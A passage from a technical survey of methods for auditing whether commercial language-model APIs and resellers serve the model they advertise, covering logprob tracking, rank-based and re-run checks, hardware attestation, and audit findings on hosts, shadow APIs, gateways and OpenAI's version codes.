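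Averaging removes only the noise that varies from request to request. If a local copy runs on a different processor from the service, its logprobs may have a slightly different average, and more readings will make that difference clearer. This is a serious problem for the method of Cai and colleagues, which compares a service with a copy running elsewhere. It matters less for the method of Chauvin and colleagues, which compares an endpoint's outputs with its earlier ones, probably produced on much the same equipment.

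The two teams also assume different kinds of provider. Cai and colleagues assume one that may cheat and may withhold logprobs or mix models to avoid being caught, while Chauvin and colleagues assume one that makes changes without announcing them. If a provider moves to new processors without announcing it, Chauvin and colleagues count an alarm as correct, whereas Cai and colleagues would count it as a false accusation. Most of the disagreement disappears once it is clear whether a test is meant to detect any change or to verify the model's identity. Noise rules out exact comparison and complicates identity checks against a copy on other hardware, but an endpoint's customers can still detect change. The negative results for text also mostly concern 8-bit quantization, and the tests in section 4 detected complete swaps of commercial models for less than a dollar.

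Noise also affects some probes more than others. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) found that token probabilities between 0.1 and 0.9 vary significantly between runs, while those close to 0 or 1 vary much less. This is because when rounding shifts the gap between two tokens' scores by a small amount δ, the probability *p* of one of them moves by about *p*(1 − *p*)δ. A shift of 0.04 moves a probability of 50% by one percentage point, but moves a probability of 99% by only 0.04 points. Probes with a near-certain answer therefore raise few false alarms, but the same factor makes them less sensitive to real updates, so it is better for an auditor to measure how much each probe varies than to choose only the steadiest ones.

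### Long conversations

Most tests take their references from conversations in which the probe is the first message. *Contagious Fingerprints* (Tian, 2026) showed that models answer the same probes differently once a conversation is under way.

Tian started eight-turn conversations from real user requests and put the probes to nine models after four turns of their own conversations. Nobody had replaced any of the models, so every flag was a false alarm. The alarm threshold was one that would flag about 5% of fresh conversations. When the probes asked for random coin flips, digits and numbers, the test flagged these models most often:

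| Honest model | Long sessions flagged |
|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 100% |
| MiniMax M3 | 53% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 34% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 24% |

The rate for the other four was at most 15%. The models' favourite "random" answers had changed. When asked for a random digit, Gemma chose 3 in 94% of fresh conversations but 7 in 77% of long ones.

Model Equality Testing did worse. When only the reference sample came from fresh conversations, it rejected each of the nine honest models in 55% to 100% of repetitions, compared with 1% to 11% when both samples came from fresh conversations. LLMmap's queries led to false alarms in 35% to 100% of sessions, partly because the models' answers began to refer to the earlier conversation.

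KBF, the test based on borderline facts, performed best. Using its own decision rule, which allows for the genuine model's inconsistency, it flagged 3% of long sessions with that model and 97% of those with a substitute. Tian ran only a reduced version of KBF, on two models.

A customer can avoid these false alarms by sending each probe in a new conversation, but this leaves the later turns of long conversations unchecked and could miss a switch of models partway through. Tian found that a model that takes over a conversation imitates the style of the earlier replies, which makes the switch harder to detect from ordinary text. A text classifier recognised 97% of DeepSeek's replies as not Sonnet's when DeepSeek had written the whole conversation, but only 72% when it had taken over from Sonnet. For Haiku the rate fell from 87% to 54%. Style seems to be the main cause, because when Tian rewrote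 the earlier replies in a third model's style, the new model's replies became more like the third model's. Random-number probes still detected the switch, but with fresh references they also caused the false alarms in the table.

Tian's remedy, Lineup, takes its references from the claimed model on the same conversation history:

1. At each turn to be checked, the auditor sends the conversation so far to the developer's own service several times, normally four.
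2. A scoring program rates how much the suspect reply and each of the references resemble the claimed model's writing.
3. The auditor works out where the suspect reply ranks among the references.
4. The auditor combines the ranks from several turns.

With *m* references, the rank is

*u* = (number of references with a lower score + V × (1 + number with the same score)) / (*m* + 1)

where V is a random number between 0 and 1. If the service is honest, the reply is just one more answer from the same model to the same history, so *u* is uniform between 0 and 1, as in section 2's rank-based test, however good or bad the scoring program is. Unlike that test, Lineup also works for closed models.

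One turn isn't enough. A reply that scores below all four references gets a *u* somewhere between 0 and 0.2, so even a substitute that always comes last falls below 0.05 only a quarter of the time. Lineup therefore adds up the evidence by a method due to the statistician Ronald Fisher:

F = −2 Σ log *u*

For *k* turns from an honest service, F follows a chi-squared distribution with 2*k* degrees of freedom. If *u* is 0.1 on each of four turns, F is 18.4 and the p-value is 0.018.

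Tian tested Lineup on Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Lineup wrongly flagged 5.6% of 160 sessions in which the model had not been replaced, close to the intended 5%. After four checked turns, it detected 81% of 240 sessions in which another model had taken over. Detection ranged from 57% when MiniMax replaced Sol to 97% when GPT-6 Luna or DeepSeek did.

An ordinary alarm threshold, set on genuine long sessions from the same period, detected 77% of the same substituted sessions. Lineup's main advantage is therefore that it doesn't need genuine sessions collected in advance, which a reseller's customer seldom has. It needs access to the developer's own service, so it can check a reseller but not the developer.

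The references should also date from about the same time as the replies. In an earlier run, Tian collected them two to four days after the replies, and Lineup flagged 3 of 24 honest sessions. This is weak evidence that the delay caused the false positives, since a test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag at least three of 24 honest sessions about 12% of the time, and the earlier run also used a different reasoning setting. But collecting the references and replies together requires nothing extra, so there is little reason to risk a delay.

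### Hidden system prompts

A provider's system prompt is also part of the context, and the customer usually can't see it. The experiment by Wang and colleagues in section 4 shows how little text it takes to mislead a test. For each of the three system prompts they added, these are the numbers of models that each test wrongly rejected:

| Added system prompt | Model Equality Testing | Rank-based test | Adapted LLMmap | AgentProv |
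|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single space | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| "You are a helpful assistant." | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Customer-service instructions, about 50 tokens | 4 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

AgentProv made its one mistake because the longest prompt changed the format in which Gemma 3 1B called its tools.

One remedy is to use a test that is less sensitive to wording, such as AgentProv. Another is to compare the number of tokens the service reports for each prompt with the number expected, which the customer can work out for an open model. If the reported number is consistently higher, the service has probably added text. Wang and colleagues found that 44% of 75 OpenRouter endpoints deviated from the model's official template in this way.

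They then ran three tests on nine endpoints, five of which reported extra tokens. Model Equality Testing rejected all five, while AgentProv accepted the four with up to seven extra tokens and rejected the one with 25. This suggests that hidden text caused most of Model Equality Testing's rejections, but only the providers know what the endpoints were running. An endpoint can have both a hidden prompt and a substituted model, and the token count comes from the provider.

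A customer may also want to know when a provider rewrites its system prompt, since that can change the model's behaviour as much as new weights can. For that customer, AgentProv's tolerance of prompt changes is a weakness. Running both kinds of test helps narrow down the cause. If the text has changed but the choice of tools hasn't, a new prompt or template is more likely than a new model.

### Sampling and reasoning settings

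Zhu and colleagues changed only the sampling settings of two open models: temperature and top-p, which restricts the choice to the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share. Their rank-based test detected these changes more reliably than MMD did. They consider this sensitivity desirable because a service that lets customers choose a temperature should use the one they chose. But if the host merely has a different default, the test raises a false alarm.

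Tian's experiments with Lineup show that the choice of score can determine which changes are flagged. On open models, Tian tried a different temperature, a top-p limit, an added system prompt and 8-bit weights. A score from a classifier trained to recognise models flagged 0% to 14% of these sessions, close to the 5% to 7% it flagged when nothing had changed. A score based on exact token probabilities flagged every session with a changed temperature. The classifier score suits a customer who only wants to know which model is answering, but it will usually miss a host that quantizes the model to 8 bits. With either score, the customer should set every available parameter explicitly in both the audit and the reference.

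Reasoning settings are harder to control, because services don't always apply them. Bruckner switched reasoning off for the one-word probes, but 0.76% of the answers, from 14 combinations of model and host, still came with a reasoning trace. Some other endpoints charged for 40 to 60 tokens per one-word answer without showing any reasoning. Bruckner excluded both groups, because reasoning changes how a model produces its answer and could make the right model look like the wrong one. A customer can check for hidden reasoning by comparing the number of tokens charged with the length of the visible answer.

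Bruckner also looked for services that store an answer and replay it when the same probe arrives again. Replayed answers would make a model look more consistent than it is, and could hide an update. They would be identical and arrive almost instantly, but Bruckner found no such case.

Many services now sell different levels of reasoning effort. A reseller can accept a request for high effort and pass it on as low effort without an error message. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* (2026) confirmed this on real services. Its audit compares pairs of answers from the same endpoint, one requested at low effort and one at high, so it needs no outside reference. If the service has lowered the effort, the two answers should be interchangeable. In controlled trials, the audit certified every service that delivered the requested effort and wrongly certified 3.7% of those that had lowered it.

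The problems must be hard enough for effort to matter. Adding up a long string of digits worked well for one model, which mostly failed at low effort and almost always succeeded at high effort, so 14 pairs were enough to detect the difference. Another model reasoned for 15,680 tokens at low effort and added up 3,840 digits correctly, so such an audit would have little difference to detect.

### What black-box tests cannot prove

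These remedies assume that the provider is not trying to fool the auditor. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that a service tuned to an auditor's known probes can pass them, however many requests the auditor sends.

A black-box test records only the answers to the probes it sent, and two different systems can agree on all of those and differ elsewhere. If the answers differ reliably from the reference, the auditor has good evidence that something has changed or that the endpoint doesn't match its reference. If they agree, the endpoint is consistent with the advertised model on those probes, but this doesn't prove its identity when the provider wants to deceive. Private probes that change often make a pass more convincing, though still not proof. Wang and colleagues accept the same limit for AgentProv, and say that even a rejection does not prove misconduct. A matching fingerprint also cannot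 rule out a hidden behaviour that was already in the model when the baseline was recorded.

Chauvin and colleagues argue that a provider would suffer more damage to its reputation if caught giving monitors special treatment than if caught making an undisclosed update. That is some reassurance about a large, well-known company, but less about an anonymous reseller. For stronger evidence, the provider would have to supply something besides the model's answers.

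### Attestation

Attestation relies on a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor that the machine's operator can't read or alter. When the service starts, the hardware computes a hash of the software and weights loaded into this environment and signs the hash with the manufacturer's key. The customer checks the signature and compares the hash with the expected one. NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell processors support this for AI models.

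Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown with Llama 3 8B on one Hopper processor. With 64 simultaneous requests, the server produced 943 tokens per second instead of 971, a loss of about 3%, and the delay before the first token rose from 68 to 79 milliseconds. With one request at a time, output fell by about 15%. These slowdowns are modest, but the experiment covered only a small model on a single processor.

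The larger obstacle is that the provider has to cooperate, by using suitable hardware and offering signed statements to its customers. Outsiders also need to know which hash to expect, so the serving software must be open to inspection and someone must publish a trustworthy hash of the weights. The developer of a closed model could publish the hash without releasing the weights. A reseller's customers could then check that the weights match the hash, and the developer's own customers could check that the weights have not changed since last month.

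Customers no longer have to trust the provider's word, but they have to trust the manufacturer's hardware and keys. The statement also covers only what the hardware measured. If the system prompt or the routing of requests lies outside the protected environment, the provider can change it without changing the hash.

Zero-knowledge proofs, which are mathematical proofs that a computation was done correctly, would remove the need to trust the hardware, but they are still far too slow. A proof for a 2,000-token answer would take about 41 days, a figure extrapolated from published timings for a 13-billion-parameter Llama model.

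### Checking answers against a trusted re-run

Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues (2025), in *DiFR*, propose a check that needs no special hardware. Their main method, Token-DiFR, uses the fact that a model's random choices are not truly random. Software generates them from a starting number called a seed. A common way to choose a token is to add a random number *g_i* to each token's score *z_i*, scaled by the temperature T, and pick the token with the highest total:

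total_i = *z_i* + T × *g_i*

An auditor who has the weights, the sampling code and the seed can recompute every *g_i*. The auditor runs the prompt and the service's answer through a trusted copy of the model and works out which token the service should have chosen at each position. If the service returned a different one, the gap between the two tokens' totals shows how serious the discrepancy is.

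Suppose that at temperature 1, token A has a score of 2.0 and a random number of 0.3, and token B has 1.5 and 0.9. Their totals are 2.3 and 2.4, so the service should return B. If it returned A, the gap is 0.1, which rounding might explain. If it returned a token with a total of 0.4, the gap is 2.0, which is much harder to explain by rounding. Token-DiFR limits the size of extreme gaps and averages over many tokens.

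In the experiments, more than 98% of tokens matched exactly. This is compatible with Cai and colleagues finding no identical answers, because if each token had a 98% chance of matching, a whole 200-token answer would match less than 2% of the time. Token-DiFR checks each token given the text that the service produced before it, so one early difference doesn't invalidate the rest of the comparison.

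On three open models of 8 to 30 billion parameters, Token-DiFR detected 4-bit quantization with an AUROC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. A subtler change, storing the model's intermediate results at 8 bits, typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect.

Noise can mislead this method too. For the largest model, running the correct weights on a different serving program caused about as much deviation as the 8-bit change did. Karvonen and colleagues left that program out of their main baseline and reported its results separately. For the same model, when the service and the auditor used different processors, the simple average could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, but a score that gives more weight to rare large gaps could. To set the tolerance, Karvonen and colleagues suggest making a small deliberate change to the trusted copy, such as the 8-bit change, and flagging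 only services that deviate more than the changed copy does.

Token-DiFR works on ordinary traffic only if the provider discloses its sampling code and lets customers set the seed. The open-source serving program vLLM already allows both. At temperature zero there is no randomness to reproduce, so customers can check many open models today without the provider's help, but they can't be certain that a match holds for requests at other temperatures. With shared seeds, the auditor can check a random sample of real answers afterwards, without special probes. The auditor must trust the local copy of the model and the software, and has direct evidence only about the sampled answers.

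In a companion method, Activation-DiFR, the provider sends a compressed record of the model's internal calculations with each answer. This method needs no shared seed and detected 4-bit quantization from two tokens. The record shows that the right model processed the text, but not that the model generated it, so Karvonen and colleagues recommend using both methods where the stakes are high.

Both methods require access to the model's weights. The developer of a closed model can use either method to check its own servers, but its customers would have to rely on the developer's report or on an outside auditor with that access.

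## What audits of live services have found

Only the provider of a live service knows what an endpoint is running. An auditor can find that the endpoint's answers have changed or differ from another host's, but usually can't check why.

### The same endpoint over time

Continuous monitoring used to be too expensive to sustain. In 2025 the developer Jacob Phillips ran a benchmark on five models four times a day, but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Logprob tracking is cheap enough that Chauvin and colleagues could query 189 endpoints from ten providers every hour for more than four months, mostly in the second half of 2025. They collected over 1.7 million responses and identified 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. In the table, endpoint-years are the total monitoring time summed across endpoints.

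| Provider | Suspected changes | Endpoints | Endpoint-years | Changes per endpoint-year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 11 | 71 | 13.0 | 0.8 |
| Fireworks | 9 | 14 | 4.1 | 2.2 |
| Nebius | 7 | 36 | 8.2 | 0.9 |
| Lambda | 6 | 18 | 3.2 | 1.9 |
| Azure | 2 | 4 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| xAI | 1 | 14 | 2.8 | 0.4 |
| Crusoe | 1 | 4 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| OpenAI | 0 | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 0 | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 0 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
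| All | 37 | 189 | 42.8 | 0.86 |

These are probably only the large changes. The researchers had no ground truth and couldn't count false alarms, so they chose a strict rule. Every hour they compared the latest 24 readings with the 24 before them, using the distance S from section 3. They reported a change only if S was above 1 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An S of 1 means that the tokens' logprobs moved by 1 on average, which makes a typical token about 2.7 times more or less likely. A light fine-tune would probably move them much less. The rule could also miss an update that a provider introduced gradually over a week, because no two neighbouring days would differ enough.

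Some of the differences between providers are very unlikely to be due to chance. OpenAI had no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. At the overall rate of 0.86 changes a year, about six would be expected, and the probability of seeing none is roughly 0.3%. Hyperbolic also had no changes, but this is much weaker evidence because the same rate predicts only one or two. DeepSeek's single endpoint was observed for about a month.

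Open-weight models account for 34 of the 37 changes, but they also made up most of the sample. OpenAI, xAI and Azure, which mainly sell closed models, had 3 changes in 11.3 endpoint-years, or 0.27 per endpoint-year. The other seven providers had 34 in 31.5, or about 1.1 per endpoint-year. Open-weight endpoints in this sample therefore changed about four times as often, although customers might expect them to be more stable because the models' weights are fixed and public.

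One change, on a Chutes endpoint, probably came from a superficial edit to the tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens, rather than from new weights. The probabilities stayed the same, and only the text of the tokens attached to them changed. Two of the 37 changes appeared on both the free and paid versions of an endpoint. Chauvin and colleagues asked some providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

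B3IT, which monitors prompts with two tied answers, also works on endpoints that don't return logprobs. In their search of 131 endpoints (section 3), Chauvin and colleagues found at least one usable prompt on 73% after trying 1,000 prompts, and on 76% after 2,000. Including endpoints that always reason before answering, which makes each probe more expensive, raised the share to 78%. All the endpoints had an average price of at most $0.50 per million tokens, so the figures may not hold for the most expensive models.

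In a separate run, the researchers monitored 53 endpoints once a day for 23 days. They counted a change only if the answers stayed close to the baseline for at least four days and then stayed away from it for at least four. Eight endpoints changed. One of these changes, discussed in the next section, is explained in the host's public changelog. Eight changes in 53 × 23 days is a rate of about 2.4 per endpoint-year, and the true rate may be higher because the rule could not register a change in the first or last four days. The measured rate is nearly three times the rate that logprob tracking found. The difference may come from the cheaper endpoints, the short period or the different rules for counting a change. B3IT's threshold responds to a small update that breaks a tie, while the logprob rule was designed to ignore small shifts.

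An endpoint can also be unstable all the time. In November 2025, Leshin and colleagues used Stability Monitor to track several hosts of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot's own endpoint showed no changes, while nearly every new fingerprint from the host DeepInfra set off a change alarm.

DeepInfra more likely spread requests over machines with different hardware or settings than replaced the model every few hours, which it had no obvious reason to do. Each fingerprint would then have captured a different mixture. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that such randomness makes it harder to distinguish an endpoint that has changed from one that is "always somewhat unstable". For an unstable endpoint, the number of alarms measures variability, and a customer would be wrong to read it as a count of model updates.

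### The same model from different hosts

If every host ran an open-weight model the same way, their answers would be statistically indistinguishable. In 2024, Gao and colleagues applied Model Equality Testing to 31 commercial endpoints serving Meta's Llama models. The test flagged 11 as different from Meta's published weights. Bruckner cites this result as evidence of the problem's scale, as do Wang and colleagues. A test with a 5% false-positive rate would flag one or two of 31 faithful endpoints, so most of the 11 differences were probably real. The survey is now mainly of historical interest, since the models are old and the hosts have had two years to change their systems.

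Newer comparisons find differences even more often. The IRIS audit in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* requested one open-weight model from several hosts on OpenRouter and found differences between hosts in 14 of 15 pairs. Leshin and colleagues compared hosts of Kimi K2 over two days in November 2025. Each host's fingerprints were closer to each other than to those of any other host, so a fingerprint was enough to recognise which host had answered.

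Bruckner's one-word answers show how large the differences are. Of the models in that study, 31 had enough answers from two or more hosts, which gave 34 pairs of hosts to compare. These are the median distances, on section 4's scale from 0 to 1:

| Comparison | Median distance |
|---|---|
| Two halves of one model's answers | 0.140 |
| The same model from two hosts | 0.227 |
| Two different models | 0.463 |

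Changing the host therefore usually matters much less than changing the model. But 10 of the 34 pairs were farther apart than the most similar 5% of pairs of different models. Llama 3.2 3B served by Cloudflare differed from the same model served by Parasail by 0.716, well above the typical distance between unrelated models. GPT-4 from Microsoft's Azure differed from GPT-4 from OpenAI by 0.392, which is surprising for two official sources but still below the median for different models.

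Even at temperature zero, the same model can give different answers on different hosts. Within a single host, repeated requests to a model gave the same one-word answer for 90.4% of the prompts. When Bruckner pooled the hosts of each model, the figure fell to 84.5%, because different hosts often repeated different answers.

IRIS's developers attribute the 14 differences they found to quantization and to the kernels that do the arithmetic. This is plausible, but they inferred it from the answers. Such differences need not indicate fraud, because honest hosts can run the same weights with different settings, as section 2 explained. Many hosts are open about their choices, and gateways acknowledge that the hosts behind them use different levels of quantization. A host that advertises and serves an 8-bit version will differ from one that serves 16 bits, though neither has deceived anyone.

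The pattern across pairs is also evidence against fraud. Six hosts form 15 pairs, and if 14 differ, at most two hosts can be alike. If every difference meant a substituted model, at least four of the six hosts would have to be cheating, each with a different substitute, and the comparison still couldn't show which ones. Ordinary variation in how hosts run a model is a simpler explanation. The share of pairs flagged also depends on the test's sensitivity and the number of answers collected, since a sensitive enough test with enough answers will distinguish almost any two setups.

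To show that a host has broken a promise, an auditor has to know what precision and settings the host advertised and compare the service with a reference that matches them. The size of the difference matters more than the p-value.

### Unofficial resellers

The strongest evidence that some sellers don't serve what they advertise comes from unofficial resellers, which most large companies would avoid. People use them because developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic do not sell to every country and their prices are high for students and small laboratories. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls these services shadow APIs. They sell access to closed models through their own accounts, get around the developer's regional restrictions and do not document where they send the requests.

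Zhang and colleagues examined 2,113 papers with public code from two 2024 conferences and found 92 projects that called a language model over the internet, 21 of which used a shadow API. By searching for the same network addresses elsewhere, they identified 17 shadow API services used in 187 papers, 116 of them peer-reviewed. Anonymous individuals ran 15 of the 17 services. Four services had shut down by the time the researchers finished writing.

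Between September and December 2025, they tested three of the services in depth, with eight models on each. LLMmap, the test that uses eight crafted queries, matched 11 of the 24 endpoints (45.83%) to a model other than the advertised one. Another three (12.5%) matched the right model, but much less closely than the official service did. The 11 mismatches are quite varied:

| Advertised model | Closest match | Endpoints |
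|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GLM-4 9B, a small open model | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | Qwen2.5 7B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | Gemma 2 9B, a small open model | 1 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat, which does not reason first | 2 |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek V3 as released in March 2025 | 1 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 |
| GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | 1 |
| GPT-5 mini | GPT-5 | 1 |

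In the last four cases, the closest match was a newer or larger model from the same family. Substituting such a model would normally save a reseller nothing, so these cases don't look like a seller passing off a cheap model as an expensive one. The reseller may have served a newer model under an old name, or LLMmap may have confused closely related models.

The two DeepSeek-Reasoner endpoints fit it much better. Model Equality Testing rejected them on both mathematics and science questions, and one scored 38.89 percentage points below the official service on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. GPT-4o mini is another strong case, because the reseller charged 9% more than OpenAI for an endpoint that looked like Qwen2.5 7B. Zhang and colleagues tested the real Qwen2.5 7B to find out whether a customer would notice. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, it scored 42.93%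 and the real GPT-4o mini scored 44.61%, so a customer who checked only GPQA would have seen almost no difference. The gap was larger on AIME, where Qwen2.5 7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o mini scored 14.44%.

The GPT-5 result is harder to believe as it stands. The two endpoints that LLMmap matched to GLM-4 9B scored only 2 to 8 points below the official GPT-5 on AIME, and a small model of that generation could not come so close. LLMmap returns the nearest model in its library even when none is near, and both endpoints were much farther from their supposed match than the official GPT-5 was from its own signature. Model Equality Testing also rejected both endpoints, so they did differ from the official GPT-5 in some way, but the model behind them was probably not GLM-4 9B.

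Two tests of LLMmap give different estimates of how many of the 11 mismatches could be errors. Zhang and colleagues set up six endpoints, three of which served a substitute. LLMmap wrongly flagged the faithful ones 3% of the time and missed the substitutes 5% of the time. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 faithful endpoints would produce less than one false mismatch on average. However, the test endpoints were simpler than a reseller's service, which may add a system prompt or change the settings. When Fang and colleagues retested genuine models, LLMmap raised five false alarms in 16, a rate that would produce seven or eight false mismatches among 24 endpoints. The true error rate probably lies between these estimates, so the cases where a second test agrees deserve much more weight than the headline figure of 45.83%.

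### When the fingerprint matches and the answers don't

A matching fingerprint did not guarantee good service either. LLMmap identified all three resellers' endpoints as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but on MedQA, a collection of questions from the US medical licensing examination, they answered an average of 36.95% correctly, compared with 83.82% for Google's own service. They also scored 40 to 43 points lower than Google's service on a test of legal reasoning.

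Zhang and colleagues suggest that the resellers served the real model but switched off or sharply reduced its reasoning to save money. A shared fault could also explain the three services' failures, since each agreed with the official answers on between 49.57% and 49.65% of the MedQA questions. Of the 17 services, 11 run on the same family of open-source relay software, and a relay that dropped a setting or shortened the prompt would affect all its users alike. The researchers did not establish the cause.

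Model Equality Testing also failed to reject one reseller's Gemini 2.5 Pro on AIME problems, even though it scored 40 points below the official service on them. In the controlled trial, the test had missed 18.67% of the substitutes. Across all models, services and question sets, it rejected 40 of 66 comparisons: 19 of 22 for one reseller, 14 of 22 for another and 7 of 22 for the third.

Such differences can distort safety research. In one experiment, the researchers used a known jailbreak and had another model rate how harmful the answers were, from 0 to 1. The official Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.90, and the resellers' versions scored about 0.67. Anyone running the experiment through a reseller would have concluded that the model was safer than it is.

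Across the 24 endpoints, an endpoint's price relative to the official price did not predict how much accuracy fell, although a sample this small could easily miss a moderate effect.

Zhang and colleagues treat a fingerprint match with another model as evidence, but not proof, that the reseller served that model. They use the term "deceptive model claim" when an endpoint's fingerprint points to a different model from the one advertised, and explain that the term describes the mismatch and does not establish the operator's intent. They apply their results only to the 24 endpoints they tested, not to the other 14 services. An endpoint that passed may have changed the next day.

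The official reference can also change over time. *Did You Get the Reasoning You Paid For?* tested three models on four dates, about two weeks apart, and found that the accuracy gap between low and high reasoning effort varied from date to date. A reference collected a few weeks before an audit may therefore make an honest reseller look dishonest, which supports section 5's advice to collect the reference and the audit data together.

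### Gateways

*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) audited ten gateways with a system called GateScope. It sends 55 questions about mathematics, science, recent events and geography, and requires the model to list its reasoning steps and final answer in a fixed format. For each answer, GateScope records features such as correctness and the number and length of the reasoning steps. A classifier trained on answers from the official services then decides whether the answer came from the advertised model.

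The researchers collected 275 answers per model from each gateway. These are the shares that the classifier attributed to the advertised model:

| Model | Gateways offering it | Official service | Lowest gateway | Median gateway | Highest gateway |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 | 98% | 47% | 87% | 95% |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 97% | 13% | 89% | 97% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6 | 96% | 55% | 87% | 96% |
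| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 | 97% | 58% | 77% | 97% |

For each of these models, at least one gateway matched or came close to the official service, so going through a gateway does not in itself make the fingerprint unreliable. The gateway at 13% for GPT-5 is very unlikely to have been passing most requests to an unmodified GPT-5. Intermediate figures are harder to interpret. A gateway at 48% might be sending half its requests to another model, or it might be sending all of them to the right model with a system prompt or setting that alters the answers just enough for the classifier to reject half. To distinguish these cases, an auditor could check whether the answers fall into two distinct groups or have all shifted a little.

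Lin and colleagues also held 25-turn conversations in which the model had to remember its assigned persona and the user's preferences. OpenAI's own GPT-4o passed the final checks in all five runs, but one gateway's GPT-4o passed in only one or two. That gateway may have served a weaker model or deleted the early part of the conversation to save tokens. Another gateway's GPT-4o mini remembered more than OpenAI's, which is a reason to doubt that it was the same model in the same configuration.

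Most gateways charged what their published prices implied, but one charged 7.6% more for GPT-4o and another charged 62.8% more. The second had identification rates of 90% or higher for GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a customer who relied on fingerprints alone would have considered it one of the better gateways.

The study names none of the gateways in full and covers only one period, so a buyer can't use it to choose between them. The researchers don't claim to know what caused the differences.

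### A branded model that looks like Qwen

A seller can also put its own name on a model that someone else trained. Bruckner found that Palmyra X5, which the company Writer markets as its own flagship model, gave almost the same one-word answers as Qwen3 235B, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The distance between the two models' answers was 0.141, and two halves of a single model's answers are typically 0.140 apart, so Bruckner could not distinguish the models.

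Averaged over all the prompts, Writer's model and Qwen3 are as close as a model is to itself. Bruckner's 165 models make 13,530 pairs, so a few unrelated models might look alike by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a match this close. The endpoint may have served Qwen3, or Writer may have built its model on Qwen3 with training too light to change these answers. Building on an open-weight model is common, and licences often allow it.

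Bruckner presents the result as a statistical finding rather than an accusation, and did not contact the companies before publication. The result is still a good reason for a customer with a policy on where its models come from to ask the seller which model Palmyra X5 derives from.

### Version identifiers from the provider

Customers would need fewer of these tests if each answer came with a reliable version number. The nearest equivalent is system_fingerprint, a short code that OpenAI returns with answers from one of its interfaces. According to OpenAI's documentation, the code identifies the configuration that handled the request. It isn't a behavioural fingerprint, despite its name. OpenAI advised developers to treat a change in the code as a sign that the system had changed.

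Ristea and Mavroudis recorded 69,600 of these codes between 11 March and 10 May 2026. They used six model names, four of which include a date and so should always refer to the same version. To rule out causes on their own side, they sent the same prompt every time, from one account and one network address, at temperature zero and with a fixed seed. Each name received 11,600 requests:

| Model name | Share of the commonest code | Different codes |
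|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-2024-05-13 | 18.8% | 37 |
| gpt-4o-2024-11-20 | 14.8% | 77 |
| gpt-4o-2024-08-06 | 10.2% | 129 |
| gpt-4o | 10.4% | 137 |
| gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 | 8.4% | 163 |
| gpt-4.1 | 7.2% | 223 |

Two randomly chosen requests to gpt-4.1 returned different codes at least 92.8% of the time, and even for the steadiest model name the figure was at least 81%. These are lower bounds because the probability that two requests return the same code is Σ*p_i*², where *p_i* is the share of code *i*, and this sum can't exceed the share of the most common code. A customer who followed OpenAI's advice would have received alerts almost constantly.

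The codes seem to identify combinations of weights, software and hardware, so 129 codes in two months does not mean that OpenAI trained 129 versions of a dated model. A large service runs many such combinations side by side, and the code a customer receives depends on which group of machines handles the request. Ristea and Mavroudis describe two processes, neither of which requires a change to the weights. The endpoint rotates among the configurations in use, and the set of configurations drifts as the provider retires some and adds others.

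The overlaps between names support this reading. The undated name gpt-4o shared 121 codes with gpt-4o-2024-08-06, which is 94% of the dated version's codes. According to OpenAI's documentation, the undated name pointed to that version at the time. The other two dated versions of GPT-4o shared no codes with any other name. There would be no reason for the codes to separate so neatly by version if they were unrelated to the weights. A code may therefore indicate which version answered, although a new code does not indicate a new version.

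Chauvin and colleagues tracked logprobs and detected no change in gpt-4o-2024-08-06 between June and December 2025. This also suggests that the weights stayed the same while the configurations rotated, but only indirectly, because the two studies cover different periods and the logprob rule ignored small shifts. Recording the codes and the logprobs together would be a better test. If the endpoint is only rotating, each code should keep its typical logprobs and the overall average should stay the same. New weights would shift the logprobs under all the codes or bring in a new set of codes.

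The result also weakens one of GateScope's indicators. Lin and colleagues counted the codes that appeared during each conversation and treated additional codes as a possible sign that the gateway had switched models. Judging by the 2026 evidence, two or three codes could instead mean that OpenAI used two or three groups of machines. OpenAI now marks the field as deprecated and has left it out of its newer interface, so customers are losing this signal.

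### How far an outside audit can go

The percentage of endpoints that an audit flags is not the percentage that differ from the reference. The correction works like section 4's estimate of dilution. If the test has a false-positive rate α and power *w*, and it flags a share *f*, the share that really differ is

(*f* − α) / (*w* − α)

For the 2024 survey of Llama endpoints, *f* is 11/31 and α is 5%. If the test detected every real difference, about 32% of the endpoints differed. If it detected only half of them, about 68% did. The test's power in the laboratory trials in section 2 ranged from below 10% to 100%, depending on the model and the alteration, and nobody knows which alterations the hosts had made. Estimates for the whole market are even less certain, because auditors pick endpoints that are popular, cheap or technically suitable.

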